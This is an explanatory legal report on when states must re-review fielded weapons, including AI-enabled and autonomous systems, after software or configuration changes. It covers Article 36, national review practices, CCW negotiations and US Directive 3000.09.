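# Re-review of fielded weapons after software or configuration changes

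## What a weapons review approves

A state's lawyers review an armed drone and approve it for use with a human operator who chooses every target. Later, the armed forces reconfigure the drone to take targeting instructions from a separate computer, without changing the airframe, camera or missiles. Does the approval still cover the drone, and if not, who has to review it again?

A weapons review is a state's formal assessment of whether using a weapon would break international law. Its main legal basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that has joined the Protocol to determine, during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether its "employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international rule binding on that state. The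 duty also covers new "means" of warfare (equipment that contributes directly to a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself) and new "methods" (how forces plan to use what they have).

During the drafting of the Protocol, some states wanted an international mechanism to judge new weapons. The proposal found little support, as the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), and each state was left to review its own weapons. According to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), these national reviews are meant to keep out weapons that no one could ever use lawfully and to restrict those that are lawful only in some circumstances. Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use. They need not foresee every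 possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" follow the stages of a procurement programme. Study starts early and, according to Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, includes research that a state pays a company or university to do, although a review at that point can be light. Development means building and testing prototypes, and usually needs a closer review. Acquisition includes buying off the shelf, and the ICRC holds that the buyer must do its own review and cannot simply rely on the opinion of the seller or another state. Adoption is entry into service, and a state that has already reviewed the weapon may need only a shorter check at that stage.

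The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) ties British reviews to three dates: the decision to fund a capability, the decision to buy particular equipment, and the day the finished equipment enters service. All three dates fall before or at fielding. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) observe in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a review ordinarily takes place at a defined point, on the assumption that its findings will hold for as long as the weapon is in use. A software update to a weapon already in service calls that assumption into question. Whether the update makes the weapon "new" is a separate legal question.

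### What reviewers ask

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sent a questionnaire to the authorities of nine states for the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, the fullest public comparison of national procedures. They report that American reviewers generally begin by asking whether the weapon's intended use would cause superfluous injury (suffering beyond what the military purpose can justify), whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that international law specifically bans. If the weapon passes all three tests, the reviewer asks whether the law restricts how forces may use that type of weapon.

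To judge whether a weapon would cause superfluous injury, reviewers weigh its military purpose against medical facts such as the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate and whether doctors could manage the injury under field conditions. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Most of the evidence on this is technical, such as the accuracy of the targeting mechanism, the failure rate and the area the weapon covers. Reviewers also check for specific bans in the treaties that bind their own state, so two states can reach different answers about the same device. For example, a party to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has to reject a mine that a non-party might accept with conditions.

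Some states consider more than this. Norwegian reviewers also look at environmental damage, ethical concerns and the difficulties of fighting beside allies with different legal obligations, and British and Belgian reviewers take human rights law into account. The Martens clause, a treaty provision, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. The ICRC would have reviewers test a weapon against those standards, but Buchan thinks state practice does not support this and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. This disagreement matters a great deal for weapons that select people as targets, because a separate test of humanity could rule out weapons that the more specific rules would allow.

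For most weapons, the outcome of a review depends on the conditions of use. Buchan gives the example of incendiary weapons, which no general rule bans outright. The rule against unnecessary suffering protects people and not buildings, so he thinks a reviewer should limit an autonomous incendiary weapon to structures and vehicles with nobody present.

It is less clear how far a review should go into the law of targeting. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause excessive civilian harm, but applying these rules depends on facts that a commander learns at the time of the attack. American reviewers therefore tend not to treat the rules as deciding whether a weapon is lawful. The ICRC accepts that commanders apply them case by case, but wants reviewers to consider them where a weapon's design makes compliance hard, as with a very wide blast radius, and to attach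 conditions. Goussac and Liivoja go further for military AI, whose lawfulness often depends less on its design than on the circumstances. They argue that a robust review has to identify the conditions of lawful use rather than give only a yes or no. Their argument is strongest for weapons whose software helps select targets, because the software's error rate is then a property of the weapon, and reviewers can ask for evidence about it before anyone deploys the system.

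### Who reviews, and what they write down

Belgium's weapons review commission has six permanent members, including a military doctor and a legal adviser, who chairs it. Sweden has an independent delegation, which was reviewing two or three weapons a year when Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed it. In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews. The United States has no single reviewing body. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own regulations, and an authorised attorney gives the opinion.

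Reviewers' powers also differ between countries. In the Netherlands, a commission advises the defence minister, whose decision binds the armed forces. Belgian and Norwegian reviewers only advise, though their superiors usually follow their advice. An American attorney acting alone generally cannot impose conditions on a weapon's use. The attorney can only recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement that someone else must issue, so a recommended condition can fail to take effect.

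Reviewers work from a technical description of the weapon, a statement of its intended use and targets, and any trial results, with medical and environmental studies where relevant. British lawyers require disclosure of live firing results and computer modelling, and they list the disclosed material in footnotes. The procurement team checks the draft to confirm that the lawyers have understood the system correctly, and two lawyers sign the review. If the weapon later changes, a reader can start from the footnoted evidence to work out whether it is still the weapon the lawyers examined. Britain also records "non-reviews", which are decisions that an item, such as a new radio, needs no review.

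Reviewers seldom approve a weapon unconditionally. Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it, and they approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence, and can include a new review after a set period. Reviewers in other countries may ask for a design change before they approve a weapon. Governments classify most reviews or keep them confidential, so outsiders rarely see these decisions.

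Few states are known to review weapons at all. The ICRC had confirmation from nine in 2006, and later estimates ran from fifteen to twenty. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, a book of 2021, counted at least twenty, which is the most recent count with names attached:

- the ICRC's nine: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States;
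- four whose reviewing authorities Jevglevskaja interviewed: Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland;
- seven that had described or affirmed their compliance in diplomatic meetings: Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Russia.

Much of the last group is counted on the basis of official assurances, so outsiders have not inspected all twenty procedures. Other states may also review weapons in secret and be missing from the count. Eighteen of the twenty are parties to the Protocol, which had 174 parties at the time, so even if the count is accurate, only about one party in ten had a review procedure. Buchan (2026) still cites a figure of fewer than 20, but takes it from a 2019 article. Experts from eight governments met in Sydney in 2024, and a summary of their meeting describes the practice as "far from universal" (reposted by barnoldlaw, 2024, in *Weapons*).

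The United States and Israel, the two states on the list that have not joined the Protocol, review weapons under national policy. The American policy dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol. The United States expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states whether or not they had joined. Some lawyers derive a duty to review from the older obligation to respect and ensure respect for the laws of war, which binds both countries, but neither government has conceded that it has a legal duty to review.

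### What the approval attaches to

Belgium's review of kinetic projectiles, rounds meant to stop a person by impact without killing, shows why the conditions of an approval matter. Specialists at the Royal Military Academy fired the rounds at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact numerically. With those results, the Belgian commission could suggest lawful ways to use the rounds and recommend guidelines, notably on safety distances. Suppose the safety distance for one round is thirty metres. A soldier who fires it at ten metres is using it outside the approval, even though the round itself hasn't changed. If the supplier switches to a stronger propellant, the test results no longer support the thirty-metre distance, and a soldier who observes it may still cause injuries that the reviewers did not consider.

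The approval thus covers a particular round in a particular manner of use. For a more complex weapon, it covers a particular configuration, which is the exact combination of hardware, software version, settings, data and connections in which the system operates. The scope of approval is the configuration, targets, environment and manner of use that the reviewers examined and allowed.

States differ on how much of the surrounding equipment they count as part of the configuration. British reviewers look at sighting equipment, data links and software that processes target data. The Netherlands and Switzerland, in a joint paper that Buchan quotes, would consider a targeting sensor when reviewing the missile system it serves. The US Army's definition, as Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded it in 2017, covered only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Under such a definition, a reviewer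 could examine a drone's missile closely but give little attention to the computer that guides it.

### Other approvals

Test and evaluation, the technical trials of a system, establishes how well a weapon performs. A legal review uses those results to determine whether a weapon that performs this way can comply with the law. A weapon can pass either one and fail the other. But the review is only as reliable as the trials it draws on, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

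Safety certification covers the risk of accidents to the people who store, carry and fire a weapon. The Netherlands keeps this largely separate from legal review. Dutch legal reviewers do not usually examine reliability, because the procurement process already does so to protect the troops, but they may consider reliability data if they are given it. This separation is a problem when an unreliable weapon endangers civilians as well as its crew.

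The US senior review is a policy decision made in addition to the legal review. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, top defence officials must approve certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They may refuse a weapon that the lawyers have found lawful, but they cannot override a legal finding that a weapon is unlawful.

### Degrees of autonomy

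The same directive classifies weapons by how much they do by themselves. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself toward an aircraft a pilot has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system, according to the directive's 2012 version as quoted in FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" once someone has activated it. Buchan gives the hypothetical example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and picks its targets by pre-programmed criteria. If trials showed that it was accurate at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurate otherwise, the reviewer would have to tell commanders about those limits.

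An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system identifies incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and, according to Buchan, makes the final decision to intercept. A battery that works this way is operator-supervised if its crew can stop the interception in time.

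*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, complains that people routinely conflate these categories. The definitions may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update the directive, whose current core dates from January 2023, as US senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the defence secretary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* gives the deadline as 90 days.

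Article 36 does not use these categories, and American policy requires a legal review for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The categories matter to a re-review because a weapon can move from one to another after its approval. The drone began as a semi-autonomous weapon, with a person selecting its targets, but a new control link can put that classification in doubt even if the drone's missile stays the same.

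## When a modified weapon counts as new in law

Article 36 contains no rule about software updates, new sensors or rerouted control links. It obliges a state to review a "new" weapon, and the drafters left that word undefined. Whether a changed drone needs a re-review, meaning a fresh legal review of a weapon that the state approved earlier, therefore depends on what makes a weapon new. The argument for re-review runs roughly as follows:

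1. A state must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare.
2. For the purpose of a legal review, what matters about a weapon is whatever bears on its lawful use.
3. A modification can alter something that bears on lawful use.
4. So a modified weapon can be new, and if it is new, the state must review it.

### Testing the argument

The ICRC would have a state review any weapon it is acquiring for the first time, even one that other armies have used for decades. On that reading, a weapon is "new" if that state has not yet reviewed it. This favours re-review, because the state's lawyers have not reviewed the modified drone either. The ICRC and Buchan also call for another review of an unchanged weapon when the state's legal obligations change, for example when it joins a treaty. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "new" a long way, and it makes sense only if the duty to review depends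 on whether the state's earlier finding still holds.

Article 36 lists study, development, acquisition and adoption. An update passes through these stages too, since a contractor develops the new version, the ministry acquires it and the armed forces adopt it. This answers the literal objection that the drafters could have listed modification or use but did not. The argument works for anything that somebody writes, buys and installs, but it is weaker for a system that alters its own behaviour during operations, because nobody develops or adopts the altered version.

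The reply also doesn't cover a force that starts using an unchanged weapon in a new way, but the word "methods" may cover that case. Buchan takes a method of warfare to be a structural way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks, as opposed to the tactics soldiers choose on the battlefield. If a whole drone force began taking its targets from a computer, that would plausibly be a new method, though one crew improvising for an afternoon probably would not be.

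The argument depends mostly on the claim that a weapon's legal identity consists of whatever affects whether it can be used lawfully. The wording of Article 36 supports this claim, since the state has to judge the weapon's "employment", and the ICRC points out that a weapon can pass review when used in one way and fail when used in another. If the name or outer casing determined a weapon's identity, a state could get approval for an ordinary artillery shell, refill it with submunitions that scatter over a wide area, and keep the approval.

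The claim is too broad, because almost any property of a weapon affects whether it can be used lawfully in some attack. Even battery life does, if the operator needs power to call off a strike. Reviewers who leave the rules of targeting to commanders, as American reviewers tend to, will count fewer properties as relevant than the ICRC would. For example, a recognition program's error rate is central for a reviewer who considers whether the weapon makes it harder to spare civilians, but it may matter little to one who considers only whether soldiers can aim the weapon at all.

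Some modifications change a weapon enough to make it new in law. Buchan imagines software that passively defends a state's own computer networks. If programmers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, the state needs a new review. Buchan also imagines engineers making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, which requires no new review because the drone functions as before. A state therefore still needs a threshold to tell which modified weapons are new.

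### The competing thresholds

The ICRC's 2006 guide gives two alternative descriptions of modified weapons that need legal review: "an existing weapon that is modified in a way that alters its function", and a weapon that has already passed a legal review "but that is subsequently modified". Only the first sets a threshold, so the second, taken literally, requires a new review after every patch to an approved weapon.

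Britain reviews a system again after "any change" in its use or capability, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2016 statement. Novel uses of existing equipment may also need a review, and data links and target-processing software need reviews of their own. When lawyers record a "non-review" of a new radio, they still consider whether it affects the performance of the drone or other platform that carries it, or of a related system, enough to require a new review of those.

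The states that answered Boulanin and Verbruggen's questionnaire in 2017 set other triggers. Germany reviews weapons that are "significantly modified". In Belgium, the commission repeats the procedure if relevant information comes to light after it has given its advice, and the defence ministry's legal director can also reopen a case. This rule covers an unmodified weapon that has done badly in a later trial, but it could miss a modification that nobody reports. Dutch reviewers can revisit an opinion on request or on their own initiative, and in 2015 they extensively rewrote one.

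Legal commentary offers two tests. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, judged case by case. He cites both the ICRC's wording and Britain's, but they support this test only partly, because neither the British sentence nor the ICRC's second formula is limited to material changes. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), a commentary on the war in Ukraine, proposes a new review when a modification significantly alters a weapon's mission, purpose or performance parameters.

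Two hypothetical updates from the drone's supplier show how the thresholds differ. The drone is as its reviewers first approved it, with an operator who chooses every target. The first update stops the maintenance log from crashing. The second replaces the program that outlines possible military vehicles on the operator's screen. The answers below are inferences from the wording of each threshold.

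| Threshold | Maintenance-log patch | New target-recognition program |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC: altered function | No re-review | Unclear, since the program still outlines vehicles |
| ICRC: any later modification | Re-review | Re-review |
| UK: any change in use or capability | No re-review | Re-review, and the program needs a review in its own right |
| Germany: significant modification | No re-review | Probably a re-review |
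| Belgium: relevant new information | No re-review | Re-review if trial results could affect the earlier advice |
| Netherlands: request or reviewers' initiative | At the reviewers' discretion | At the reviewers' discretion |
| Buchan: material change | No re-review | Probably a re-review |
| Lieber Institute: mission, purpose or performance | No re-review | Re-review if performance has changed significantly |

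Under nearly all the thresholds, the patch would not trigger a re-review. The new program is harder to classify. In general terms, its function is the same as before, and so are the drone's mission and purpose. But the program may outline the wrong vehicle more or less often than the old one did, and nobody can know that without trials. Deciding whether to hold a re-review therefore requires some of the same evidence as the re-review itself. A supplier's assurance that the new program does the same job as the old one should not be enough to rule out a re-review.

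Knowing that the new program is better on average doesn't help much either, because it might recognise tanks more reliably but ambulances less reliably. The British wording handles this well by counting a change in capability whether or not it is an improvement.

One objection to the ICRC's second formula is that a broad reading would cover every patch. A body like Sweden's delegation is used to reviewing two or three weapons a year, and a single drone with monthly updates would add twelve cases a year, most of them about things like maintenance logs. If each case needed trials, medical evidence and a signed opinion, reviewers would either delay harmless repairs or stop reading carefully.

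The objection is strong against a full review of every patch, but much weaker against a short check. Even the maintenance patch needs somebody to confirm that it affects only the log, because the engineers who wrote it may not have considered what else depends on the code they changed. A record like Britain's "non-reviews" would take a lawyer little time and would provide evidence if the patch turned out to matter. A broad duty to check and a narrower duty to review in full seems to be the most workable reading of the ICRC's two formulas, though the guide does not state this explicitly.

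### When small changes add up

Short checks can miss changes that build up over several updates. Suppose an armed force treats an update as material if it raises the share of civilian lorries that the program wrongly marks as military by at least two percentage points. Ten updates follow, each adding half a point. If reviewers compare each update only with the previous version, none reaches the threshold, and the share rises by five points without a lawyer reviewing the result.

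The remedy is to compare each version with the one the lawyers last approved. In this example, the fourth update brings the total to two points and triggers a re-review. The version approved in that re-review becomes the new baseline, and the eighth update triggers another re-review.

Article 36 fits a comparison with the approved weapon better than a comparison with the previous version, because the state's legal finding was about the approved weapon. The Lieber Institute commentary also compares the modified weapon with the one the state already reviewed. Buchan's material-change test would work with either comparison, so a state that adopts it needs to specify which one it means.

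Changes can also interact, and these effects are harder to assess than the total increase in a single error rate. For example, one update might let the drone fly farther from its operator, while another compresses the video to save bandwidth, which delays the picture slightly. Engineers test the longer range with the old video and the new video at the old range, and both results are acceptable. But at the new range with the new video, the operator sees a street as it was several seconds earlier, and a family may have walked into it since. Comparing the changes separately doesn't reveal this problem, so someone has to examine the whole current configuration.

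That requires a complete record of what has changed since the approval, and someone to keep it. Germany maintains a project team for a product's entire life cycle, and that team would be well placed to keep the record. The Netherlands sometimes sets a date for the next review, which is a useful backstop because the review falls due even if nobody has noticed that changes have accumulated.

Australia's 2024 guide, as Buchan quotes it, goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Some scholars think the law requires something similar. Buchan disagrees, arguing that Article 36 applies to a weapon in service only when a material change has made it new. Going by the text, Buchan seems right that Article 36 does not require a permanent review. But a state can only know that small changes have added up to a material one if it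 tracks them throughout, so in practice the two positions differ mainly over whether lawyers or engineers do the tracking.

### Weapons modified at the front

The war in Ukraine has tested these rules under much harsher conditions than ordinary procurement does. Ukrainian forces have fitted commercial drones to carry hand grenades and have altered the grenades to fall like bombs. Some soldiers put the grenade in a plastic fishing-bait container and set the fuse to explode on impact. Others attach 3D-printed fins and other parts. These weapons have knocked out Russian tanks. Article 36 binds both Russia and Ukraine because they are parties to Additional Protocol I.

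The Lieber Institute commentary considers the drone, the grenade and the combination separately. A drone bought in a shop is arguably not a weapon, and the buyer need not review it as one. Two American law professors, Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, argue that a standard truck does not become a weapon system when someone mounts a rocket launcher on it, because nobody designed the truck for attacks. But once a unit has designed and fitted a grenade mount, the drone is arguably part of a weapon system that needs a review.

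Whether the grenade counts as new depends on how far the alterations change its mission, purpose or performance. Even if neither the grenade nor the drone is new, dropping grenades from drones may be a new method of warfare. A reviewer would then concentrate on whether soldiers can direct the grenades at a specific military objective and limit their effects. Treating a new method as a reason for review matters beyond Ukraine because it covers cases in which a force combines two lawful, unaltered objects.

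In the commentary's examples of its performance test, a change that makes a submachine gun more durable needs no new review, and a modest increase in a howitzer's range does not necessarily need one, but altering an artillery round to scatter submunitions does. One passage, however, uses a different test, which requires a full national review when an alteration raises doubt about whether the weapon is lawful. A modification may transform a weapon's performance without raising such doubt, and then only the performance test requires a review. The performance test is safer because people who are pleased with a new weapon may be slow to doubt its legality.

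It is harder to settle who should review modified weapons in wartime. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army for more than two decades, read the negotiating history of Article 36 as placing the duty on national governments, for example on a defence ministry. But Ukrainian drone units have shared modifications in chat groups and used them soon afterwards with little oversight. Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to have legal advisers available to military commanders, and the commentary suggests that such an adviser could make a preliminary check near the front. The adviser would send substantial changes to the national authority, and commanders could use weapons with lesser changes straight away.

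This is sensible for grenades but less convincing for software. A lawyer can inspect a grenade's fins and watch a few test drops, but the effect of a new recognition program appears only in systematic trials. Buchan accepts that commanders and their advisers can sometimes carry out reviews themselves, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to review AI-enabled weapons, or access to people who have it.

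Britain and Belgium have faster review procedures that don't leave the decision to the unit that made the change. When British forces urgently need a weapon that developers have built or altered in response to battlefield events, lawyers can give their review orally and follow it with full written advice. In Belgium, legal advisers can check for forbidden uses if the commission cannot meet in time, for example when troops abroad need to borrow another state's ammunition.

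American policy generally forbids unauthorised modification, which can discourage improvisation, according to the Lieber Institute commentary. International law requires no permission to modify a weapon, so a state could let its soldiers experiment freely and require a legal check only before they use the modified weapon in combat.

### Other legal grounds for looking again

A state that rejects the broad reading of "new", or never joined the Protocol, may still have to re-review a modified weapon. One ground is the older duty to respect and ensure respect for the laws of war, in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions. Buchan argues that a state cannot fulfil this duty without reviewing new weapons before fielding them.

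The resulting duty is narrower than Article 36 in two ways. It does not require reviews during study or development, and it covers only the laws of war, not the state's other international obligations. The first limit matters little for a re-review, because a modified weapon is usually in use or about to be. The second could matter more, since a state might, for instance, leave human rights law out of its review of a modified surveillance system. The older duty also does not settle which changes require a review, because a state can ensure respect for the law without legally reviewing every patch.

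Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions in attack, applies to each attack and requires those who plan it to do everything feasible to minimise harm to civilians. A commander who knows that the drone received a new recognition program last week, but has accuracy figures only for the old one, cannot estimate the danger to civilians properly and may have to ask for new figures, choose another weapon or restrict how the crew uses this one. These precautions do not produce a general finding that other commanders can rely on, and they help little if nobody has told the commander about the update.

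That is partly why the legal advisers under Article 82 matter even where they have no power to review weapons. Buchan reports that participants at a 2023 expert meeting stressed that the users of an autonomous weapon and their lawyers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved it, including the command arrangements and the kind of threat. An adviser who knows those conditions can notice when the weapon no longer meets them.

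The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review of a cyber capability. Biller and Schmitt warn that cyber operations may move too fast for such advice to be a meaningful review.

The customary status of Article 36 is still disputed. Custom arises from general practice that states accept as legally required. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few non-parties remain whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of it, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Courts have sometimes avoided this problem by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom. Buchan points to the Protocol's membership as support for customary status, along with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already contained a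 duty to review weapons. The evidence against it is that few states are known to conduct reviews and that the United States opposes it, calling reviews only a best practice. Some writers accept a customary duty that is narrower than Article 36.

The ICRC's argument for a duty to review weapons does not depend on how many states accept one. It reasons that because international law forbids every state to use illegal weapons, a state that takes the ban seriously has to check what it acquires. This does not quite establish a duty, since a state that never reviewed anything but happened to use only lawful weapons would not have broken the ban. The argument does show how reckless such a state would be, and it applies to modified weapons as much as to newly bought ones. States outside the Protocol still have no settled threshold for when a modification requires review, because lawyers disagree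 on whether customary law requires even the original review.

### The Geneva text

States have been negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the talks may yet produce a more specific rule. The Convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and Türkiye. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems worked from a draft that the group's Dutch chair revised during the talks.

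The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) deals with modifications separately. It advises states in one paragraph to conduct legal reviews, repeating the formula of Article 36, and in the next to review any further development or modification of an existing system that has "a significant impact" on its "target identification, selection, and engagement functions" or on its anticipated effects. This threshold is easier to apply than "material" or "significant" alone because it names the functions that matter. A new target-recognition program clearly concerns target identification, though reviewers would still have to decide whether its impact was significant. A patch to the maintenance log would fall well short of the threshold.

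The modifications clause, however, calls for a review only against the laws of war, while the paragraph before it refers to international law in general. It also covers only changes to existing lethal autonomous weapons, which the draft describes as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The drone with an operator who chooses each target would normally fall outside that description, and so would a change to its recognition program. If a later change let the drone do all three tasks alone, it would become a lethal autonomous weapon for the first time, and the general paragraph on reviews would apply. A series of changes that reduced the operator's role without removing it could stay outside both paragraphs.

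The draft changed again in 2026. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the requirements for a weapon's whole life cycle, notably testing in realistic and variable conditions. On 3 September the chair presented a revised text, with new language reflecting that states have different obligations. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had also adopted "material" throughout, because terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Buchan uses "material" too, but a reviewer cannot decide from that word alone what to do with a new recognition program.

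A bigger change was from "should" to "must". In December the paragraphs on reviews were recommendations. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that now used "must". In Türkiye's view, the word reflects only the obligations that each state already has, creates no new ones and does not amount to an admission that the rules are customary law. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this understanding the paragraph does not make Article 36 binding on it.

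The experts adopted their report by consensus that evening. At the preparatory meeting for the CCW's next review conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The December wording on modifications is therefore good evidence of what states were negotiating about, but it is not a substitute for the text they adopted.

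By then, 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Review Conference, which had to decide by consensus, met in Geneva in November. According to Jurist, it failed on 21 November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether that instrument will be binding. Until then, a state that modifies an autonomous weapon has no Geneva rule to apply and must rely on Article 36, the older duties and its own procedures.

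## Which changes reopen an approval under United States policy

Of the publicly known national procedures, the American one has the most detailed rules on changes to a weapon. These rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its latest known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. The directive covers armed platforms and guided munitions with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

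### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 text of the directive was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) came out in late March. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by 3 September and required a review every year. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so anyone who relies on the 2023 rules should first check for a newer text. Congress may know sooner than the public, because the secretary must notify its defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

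A yearly revision can affect weapons that nobody has modified. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the Pentagon to extend its definition of an autonomous weapon system beyond the drone or missile that strikes to include the software that selects targets and directs weapons. If the Pentagon did so, a targeting program that needs no senior review today could need one even if its code stayed the same.

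### Three triggers

The 2023 directive deals with changes in three places, and each has its own threshold:

- **Legal review:** any intended modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.
- **Test and evaluation:** any change after the initial operational trials, with further tests if the change creates or revises an operating state.
- **Senior review:** a change to an approved autonomous weapon that is substantial enough to take it outside the earlier approval.

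The rule on legal review is the broadest. It requires the heads of the military services to ensure that lawyers review "the intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of these weapons. The word "intended" means the review must come before the change, and the rule does not limit "modification" to important changes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) also required legal reviews, but its corresponding sentence did not mention modifications. The 2023 wording therefore comes close to the ICRC's second formula, under which any later modification of a reviewed weapon needs a new review.

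Directive 3000.09 leaves the details of a legal review to other documents, chiefly Directive 2311.01 of July 2020, which governs the Pentagon's law of war programme. It requires the lawyers to consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. It does not define "modification" or set a minimum length for the review. Read literally, it would require a lawyer to review every patch, but a short written check, like the British "non-review", might be enough for most patches.

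Under the testing rule, any change made after a weapon's initial operational trials must go through "appropriate" testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Software tests must also identify any new operating states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees weapons testing for the Pentagon, can require additional tests for each new or revised state. Changes in how the system moves between states may require new operational trials of the whole weapon.

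The 2012 text was stricter in that it required tests of each new or revised operating state and left only the whole-system trials to the director. In the 2023 text, both depend on the director's instructions, which makes the resources of the director's office important. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

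Senior review has the highest threshold for reopening an approval. Before formal development, a weapon subject to this review needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, its intended missions, environments, or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. The difference must also put the modified weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

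This wording makes the approved weapon, rather than the previous version, the baseline for comparison, so the effects of small updates count together. The 2012 text had no equivalent clause. It required senior approval for every non-exempt weapon but did not specify how far that approval covered later modifications.

A different rule applies when a modification makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous. The weapon needs its first senior review, however small the change, unless an exemption applies. The drone that starts taking targets from a computer may fall under this rule.

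The requirement for approval before "formal development" is awkward to apply to software. Under the directive, formal development in smaller programmes begins after the preliminary design review, an engineering milestone that a two-week update may never have. The requirement for approval before fielding is easier to apply, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, regardless of how it was purchased.

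### Operating states and transitions

The directive defines an operating state as a "variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". An imaginary autonomous aircraft could have five states: standby, searching, tracking, engaging and returning to base. Its state transition matrix would be a table of which states can lead directly to which others.

| From / to | Standby | Searching | Tracking | Engaging | Returning |
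|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Searching | no | – | yes | no | yes |
| Tracking | no | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Engaging | no | no | yes | – | yes |
| Returning | yes | yes | no | no | – |

Each of the five states could lead to any of the other four, which makes 20 possible transitions, counting searching to tracking and tracking to searching separately. In this design, the engineers allow ten and block ten. Testers need evidence about both groups, because the aircraft has to move from tracking to engaging when it should and must never jump straight from searching to engaging.

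Suppose an update adds a sixth state, holding, in which the aircraft circles after losing radio contact. There are now 6 × 5 = 30 ordered transitions. The ten new ones are the five ways into holding and the five ways out of it. In general, adding one state to *n* existing states creates 2*n* new transitions. The engineers may block most of the ten, but they have to consider each one. For example, they have to decide whether an aircraft that was tracking a tank when the radio failed can go from holding to engaging without hearing from anyone.

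The number of states depends on how finely engineers describe the system. The word "vector" in the definition means that a state can combine several variables. If the original description also recorded whether the radio link was working, the five states would become ten, and the 20 possible transitions would become 90. The directive does not set a level of detail, so the same update could create a new state in one contractor's description but not in another's.

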